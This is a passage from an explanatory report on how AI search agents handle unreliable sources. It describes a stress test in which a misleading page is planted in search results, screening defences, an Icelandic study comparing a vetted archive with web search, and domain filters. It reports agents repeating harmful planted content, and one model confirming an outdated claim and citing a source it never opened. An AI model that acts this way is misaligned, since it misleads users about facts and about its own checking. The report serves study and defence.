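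The researchers wrote 300 harmless questions in five risk categories, including misinformation, biased content and covert advertising. For each question, they added one unreliable page to the end of the genuine search results, of which there were usually five. A second model checked the agent's answer for the specific harm the page could cause. The page appeared only in the first search, so an agent that searched again could find better evidence. The table shows how often the answers contained the harm.

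| Model | One search, using the user's own words | Up to three searches of the model's choice | Several rounds of search and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | – |

Without the added page, the failure rate averaged below 1%, so the page caused nearly all the failures. But the rates don't estimate how often search agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Dong and colleagues kept a question only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, failed with the bad page and succeeded without it, and discarded four out of five of the misinformation questions they drafted. The differences between models and between search methods are more informative than the rates themselves.

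In the screening test, GPT-4.1 mini first read the search results and removed pages it considered unreliable. It caught 44.2% of the bad pages, and the failure rate fell by about half for both agents tested. A reminder in the prompt to beware of unreliable sites had little effect. GPT-4.1 mini recognised many of the bad pages when detection was its only task, but used such pages freely when answering the question. This is a good reason to make screening a separate step.

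The 44.2% probably overstates how well the screen works. The researchers reviewed its reasoning and found that it had mostly caught pages whose creators had made little effort to seem reliable. It may do worse on careful fakes because, as Schlichtkrull notes, true and false text can look the same. A model can imitate the style of a reliable article, so a screen needs outside evidence about the claim or the source.

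Screening also removes sound pages by mistake, which the catch rate doesn't measure. In a separate sample of 8,933 ordinary search results, Dong and colleagues' model flagged 4.3% as coming from content farms (sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic) or similar low-quality sites. Suppose that 43 of every 1,000 results are bad and that the screen catches 44.2% of them, or about 19 pages. If it wrongly removes 2% of the other 957, it also loses about 19 sound pages. At an error rate of 5%, it loses about 48, more than twice the number of bad pages it removes. Whether that lowers accuracy depends, as with a source filter, on whether other pages contain the same facts.

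In the same study, agents also failed more often when they received fewer search results, because the bad page then made up more of what they read. Any filter that removes most of the reliable pages but misses one bad page can therefore make the model fail more often than it would with no filter.

### Better instructions, and newer models

Instructions can help, even though a reminder had only a weak effect. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on questions for which the search results include misleading evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in the table above, gave only 12 correct answers out of 100. A general instruction to verify what it found raised this to 28, and two stronger versions raised it to 67 and 64. The model could evidently use the good evidence, but did not do so by default.

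GPT-5 mini's resistance in SAFESEARCH may have a similar cause. Dong and colleagues examined summaries of its reasoning from 842 trials. The model failed in 15% of trials where the summary discussed how credible the sources were, and in 35% of the rest. This is only a correlation, and harder questions might have caused both the failures and the missing discussion. Trials where the summary warned against the bad page did not have fewer failures. The model failed in 19% of them and in 14% of the others.

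### Pages that the model never opens

All these methods depend on the model reading its evidence, and often it doesn't. Many search tools first return a list of pages with a short extract, or snippet, from each, and the model must decide which to open. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, October 2026) tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, so a model could get them right from memory only by a lucky guess.

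GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it used its own web search. In one of these cases, it had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier. Neither a trusted-domain list nor a background check on PayPal would have prevented this error, because a company's own site is about the best source on who runs it.

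Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same ten results for each question. The share of cases in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Luna's share fell to 9.9%, so whether a model opens pages depends on the search tool as well as the model. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For the open models on sports facts, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Overall accuracy on plain questions was still high, between 86% and 95%.

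Putting the full page in the prompt removed many of the errors. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the same page was in its prompt. Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16, so some models still rely on what they learned in training even with the correct page in the prompt.

Screening requires fetching the whole page, because a misleading page can have a harmless two- or three-line snippet. If the screen reads the full text but the answering model reads only the snippet, they are judging different evidence. Most of the fact-checking systems discussed earlier largely avoid this problem by placing long passages in the prompt, but a chatbot that decides which pages to open does not.

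### A list anyone can inspect, or a judgement that reaches every site

The best argument for a list is that people can check it. Its owner can publish it, a newspaper left off it can object, and a researcher can count how many left-leaning and right-leaning sites it contains. A list also treats a website the same way every day, and nothing written on a page can change the result. Dong and colleagues found that more persuasive pages caused more failures, but a persuasive page on a blocked site never reaches the model.

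A model's ratings of sources shift with the wording of the prompt and don't always match how it uses those sources. The company that provides the model can also replace it overnight. A developer can record the reasons the model gives for rejecting a page, which helps in answering complaints, but those reasons may not be what led to the rejection.

A model can judge sources that a reliability list doesn't cover. News raters are unlikely to review the South African law firm whose web page helped PolitiFact check a claim about murder law, but a model can read the page and see that it discusses the relevant ruling. A model can also doubt a trusted source. Given the airline's denial, for example, it could have questioned the false story about a Chinese cargo plane that well-rated outlets repeated.

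A builder could use a list for the sites it covers and a model only for unrated domains. That would keep most decisions open to inspection without discarding every page from an unrated domain. But the model would mainly be assessing the outlets it has the least information about and describes worst, so it would have to rely on the page's content and on whether independent pages confirm it.

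## A vetted archive against open web search: Iceland's EU information service

A service can go further than a trusted-domain list by restricting the model to articles that its own editors have approved. Evrópuvefurinn, a website where the University of Iceland answers the public's questions about the European Union, had an archive of such articles. Einarsson and colleagues compared answers drawn from this archive with answers drawn from open web search before the site's relaunch for the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

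Evrópuvefurinn answers questions instead of checking claims, so it gives no verdicts and there are no reference labels to score it against. An answer counts as accurate here if a reviewer judged it accurate. The trade-off still applies, because restricting sources can leave the model with too little material. The 45 test questions about common misconceptions were also close to fact-checking.

### 287 questions, each answered twice

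The archive held 742 answers that 87 contributors had written between 2011 and 2013, during Iceland's previous bid for EU membership. About 670 of them dealt with the EU. In archive mode, a program picked the archived answers closest in meaning to the question and passed them to Google's Gemini, which was instructed to indicate if they did not contain enough information. In web mode, Gemini ran its own searches and chose its own pages. Its prompt listed 97 domains to prefer over blogs and opinion columns, but no program enforced this preference.

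The service had no users yet, so a language model wrote the questions from passages on esbvaktin.is, a doctoral student's fact-checking project about the referendum. The 287 questions covered policy arguments, positions in the debate, history, misconceptions, comparisons with countries such as Norway, and the vote itself.

Five reviewers produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers, 262 from the archive and 187 from the web. The reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, were social science students with a background in European affairs (three master's students, a doctoral student and an undergraduate). They were paid about €10 per answer. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and could flag any source it cited.

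### Half the questions were beyond the archive

Web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations and archive answers in 48.5%. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 of the questions. Only the web answer addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and only the archive answer did in 8.

The table gives the share of evaluations in which an answer passed each criterion, first for all answers and then only for those that addressed the question.

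| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, question addressed | Web, question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The comparison in the first two columns is unfair to the archive, because an answer that only admits a lack of information tends to fail several criteria at once. Among answers that addressed the question, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the archive did better on the other two criteria. But this second comparison may favor the archive, since the questions it could answer may have been the easier ones.

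Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that, out of 100 evaluations, the archive produced about 43 accurate answers, 5 inaccurate ones and 52 that did not address the question, while web search produced about 78, 14 and 8. Using only the archive therefore means losing 35 accurate answers to avoid 8 or 9 inaccurate ones. If a non-answer does neither good nor harm, that is worthwhile only when an inaccurate answer does at least four times as much harm as an accurate one does good. The threshold is closer to seven times if the two modes are equally accurate when they do answer, which is consistent with the data.

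The archive system was at least open about most of its failures to address the question, since 87% of those answers contained a standard disclaimer that Evrópuvefurinn's material was insufficient. The models that DeVerna and colleagues gave PolitiFact summaries did much worse, often rating a claim even when the matching article was missing. Einarsson and colleagues argue that such a refusal is close to what people should want from a public service, although they score it as a failure.

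However, the disclaimer did not reliably identify answers that failed to address the question. It appeared in 70% of all archive answers, which implies that about half of the answers reviewers accepted as addressing the question also contained it, presumably because the articles covered only part of the question.

A system could try the archive first and search the web only when the archive's answer is inadequate. If the 179 questions were typical, such a system could have addressed about 95% of them, half from vetted articles. But if it used the disclaimer to decide when to search, it would replace many acceptable archive answers with web answers.

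### How much of the gap comes from an old archive

Nobody had updated the archive since 2013, so it could not cover Brexit or the 2026 debate. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that its coverage is weakest where the debate has moved on. Their breakdown by type of question supports this only in part. The archive failed on 59% of evaluations about positions in the debate, but nearly as often (55%) on those about historical context, and on only 31% of those about the referendum itself. The last figure comes from just 12 questions, and some of the historical questions may concern events after 2013. Even so, the archive's age probably doesn't explain all the failures. The researchers report no check on whether the archive held relevant articles that the search missed, so poor retrieval may also have lowered coverage.

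Web search also had an advantage it might not have with real users. The questions were written from passages on esbvaktin.is, and that site was the most cited domain in the web answers, with 84 citations. The model found those pages through its own searches; Einarsson and colleagues did not supply them. A question written from a public web page is likely to have an answer on the web, just as a search for a claim taken from a fact-check is likely to return leaked evidence. Questions from the public might therefore narrow the gap in coverage, but they are unlikely to close it.

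An up-to-date archive would surely do better than this one, but somebody has to maintain it, and the referendum date shows how fast such material ages. On 28 May 2026, during the review period, Parliament approved the vote, and one reviewer objected to a web source partly because it predated the confirmation.

### What the reviewers flagged

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). These rates aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag an archive article only as outdated, since editors had already vetted the archive. The study therefore can't show how much more trustworthy the archive's sources were.

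Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. The flags fell on about 10% of the 1,088 citations, but they affected more than a third of the answers because answers averaged nearly six citations each. The chatbot audits showed the same effect.

Reviewers explained 77 of these flags. In 17 comments they objected to a partisan or otherwise biased source, in 16 to an opinion piece, and in 15 to a second-hand report when the original was available. The objection to second-hand reports is about good practice more than reliability, since a news story about an official report can be accurate. The 35% is therefore not an estimate of how often web answers relied on misinformation.

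No rule based on domains could reproduce some of the reviewers' judgements. Vísir, a mainstream news site, received eight flags, but every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by an outside contributor, not on the site's own reporting. One reviewer flagged a source when an answer used it for facts, but found the same source suitable in an answer about what people were saying in the debate.

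Each flag was usually one reviewer's opinion. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs might seem to favour the EU. One reviewer did argue with the politics of an opinion piece, comparing membership talks to attending five job interviews for a post one does not want. But the outlets with the most flags were also those the Icelandic public rated least politically independent in a 2024 survey, so the reviewers' views were not unusual.

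Reviewers found 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the other web answers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they read or whether they addressed the question. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency and topical fit carry "no signal" about an answer's sources. That is a little too strong, because flagged answers scored 3 to 10 points lower on all four criteria the paper cites, and a larger sample might have confirmed some of those gaps. But the differences are too small for a reader to rely on. A well-written answer can rest on a campaigner's blog, and readers are unlikely to notice unless they check the links.

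### A list in the prompt and a list in the search tool

The flagged pages reached the answers even though the prompt asked for better ones. To measure the effect of that instruction, the researchers ran the 287 questions twice more in web mode, once with the full prompt and once without its section on choosing sources. Of the 574 requests, 549 succeeded. The section raised the listed domains' share of citations from 12% to 21%. Citations to those domains rose from about 160 to 250, while citations to other sites fell from about 1,170 to 935.

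The request was mild, since the prompt allowed other reputable sources where the list had gaps, and the gaps were large. The list omitted Vísir and RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. These two outlets supplied 13% of the citations even with the list in the prompt. A stricter instruction might have had more effect, as it did in *DRNOISE*. The result shows that this prompt was weak, and a developer would need to count the citations to know whether another prompt worked better.

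An apparently minor technical change altered some citations more than the list did. The web answers never cited RÚV in the main test, but in the second experiment they cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. Both tests used the same model, questions and search tool, and nearly the same prompt. But the second experiment ran on different days and made the model return its citations in a fixed format, whereas in the main test the researchers extracted them from reference lists the model had written. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers recorded citations. An audit of one set-up may not hold for another, even with the same model.

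Search tools can enforce a source restriction that a model might not follow if it were only written in the prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, developers can limit results to up to 100 domains or block up to 100, and each entry also covers its subdomains. The Icelandic list of 97 domains would just fit, but the Japanese list of 1,397 would not. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes similar filters, but a single request can't include both allowed and blocked domains. An entry can include a path, such as example.com/blog, so a developer could in principle block a newspaper's opinion section and keep its news if the two have separate addresses.

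An organisation can also set the list centrally instead of leaving it to individual developers. Anthropic lets administrators restrict which domains the tool searches. In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, an individual request could narrow the organisation's list but not widen it.

Gemini, the model in the Icelandic study, offers less control over which sites it searches. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* documents a way to exclude domains but no way to allow only chosen ones. A reply to vishalanand.ai's question on Google's developer forum, *How to Restrict Gemini Grounding Search to Specific Domain(s)?*, recommends a separate search product for that. The product requires verification of external websites, which could be impractical for a list of other people's sites.

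Developers can work around this with another search engine. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, switches Gemini to a different engine by default when a request contains domain filters. Parallel, a search provider that works with Gemini, accepts up to 200 filter entries, and an entry can be an address ending such as .gov. A developer could therefore include a country's government sites without listing each one. Niwa and colleagues used Japanese registry endings in the same way.

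The enforcement of block lists also needs testing. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the retrieved sources in 13 of 213 tests. Another participant could not reproduce the fault, and it did not recur in the developer's next few runs, so it may have been temporary or a set-up mistake. OpenRouter describes a more predictable failure, in which block lists sent through its service to OpenAI's search have no effect and produce no error message. A builder can catch both problems by comparing the retrieved addresses with the block list.

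Even a filter that works perfectly may reduce coverage. In the second experiment, strict enforcement would have removed nearly four-fifths of the citations the model chose with the list in its prompt. The model would have found substitutes on listed sites for some of those answers and abstained on others. Nobody seems to have run the 287 questions with the list enforced, which would show how much coverage is lost with a trusted-domain list, compared with the 43 points lost by using the archive alone.

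### Should a public body choose the sources?

Einarsson and colleagues are wary of using such a list in a public service. They argue that it gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is uncomfortable for a public body and in tension with open access to information. People also disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and it is not obvious that the provider of an AI service should decide.

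The list in their own prompt shows that the worry is reasonable. Of its 97 domains, 19 belong to EU institutions, which are the natural authority on EU law but also represent one side in any membership talks. The news section includes only two Icelandic outlets, both of which publish in English. It also includes the website of European Movement Ireland, although one reviewer flagged an article as not neutral because the European Movement had published it. These choices need not reflect bad faith, since the list came from a fact-checking project's ratings of sites it had used. But if the list had been enforced as a filter during a referendum campaign, opponents of membership would have had a fair complaint. The funding could have made them more suspicious, because Iceland's foreign ministry paid for the service and the government had proposed the vote. However, the service was editorially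 independent, and the ministry had no role in the study.

One argument for choosing sources is that people who consult a public service on a disputed question rely on the institution to stand behind its facts and sources, as Einarsson and colleagues themselves point out. A university that links to an anonymous blog as evidence lends the blog its credibility, and it can hardly disclaim responsibility because a search engine ranked the page highly. Anyone can still visit a site that the service leaves out of its answers. If the service doesn't make a list, the search engine and the model determine which sources it uses, and neither is accountable to Icelandic voters.

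Public bodies already choose what to tell voters. The law requires Iceland's National Electoral Commission to inform the public about any question put to a referendum, and in August 2026 it began sending a brochure to every household, as its *Referendum information brochure* (2026) records. The commission is responsible for everything in the brochure. The authorities left voters to judge anything else they might read. Five days before the vote, six public bodies urged people to be vigilant about referendum material, according to the Data Protection Authority's *Stay informed and think critically in the run-up to the referendum* (2026).

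The argument about open access is much stronger against restricting what people can read than against restricting what an institution cites in its own name. It also applies to the archive, whose editors chose every article and whose contents Einarsson and colleagues treat as trusted. A source list could still be biased or secret, but a service can reduce that risk by publishing the list and letting sites appeal. These steps will not be enough in a small language like Icelandic, because trustworthy pages on many of the questions are scarce or missing. With a strict list, the service would often give the same answer as it did with the old archive, that it does not have enough information.

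Einarsson and colleagues suggest some lighter measures, which they have not tested on readers. A service could show readers where each source comes from, use trust labels from an independent body, or let readers choose which kinds of site a search may use. They also suggest adding Evrópuvefurinn's own articles to the preferred sources in web mode. They had left these out so that the test would measure only outside sources, but reviewers noticed web answers that cited weaker pages when the archive had a better one, for example on the Maastricht criteria for adopting the euro.

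The main recommendation is that public services record which sources their answers cite, have people check them and publish the results. No such results seem to have appeared for Evrópuvefurinn since the referendum, so it is still unknown how it handled questions from actual voters.
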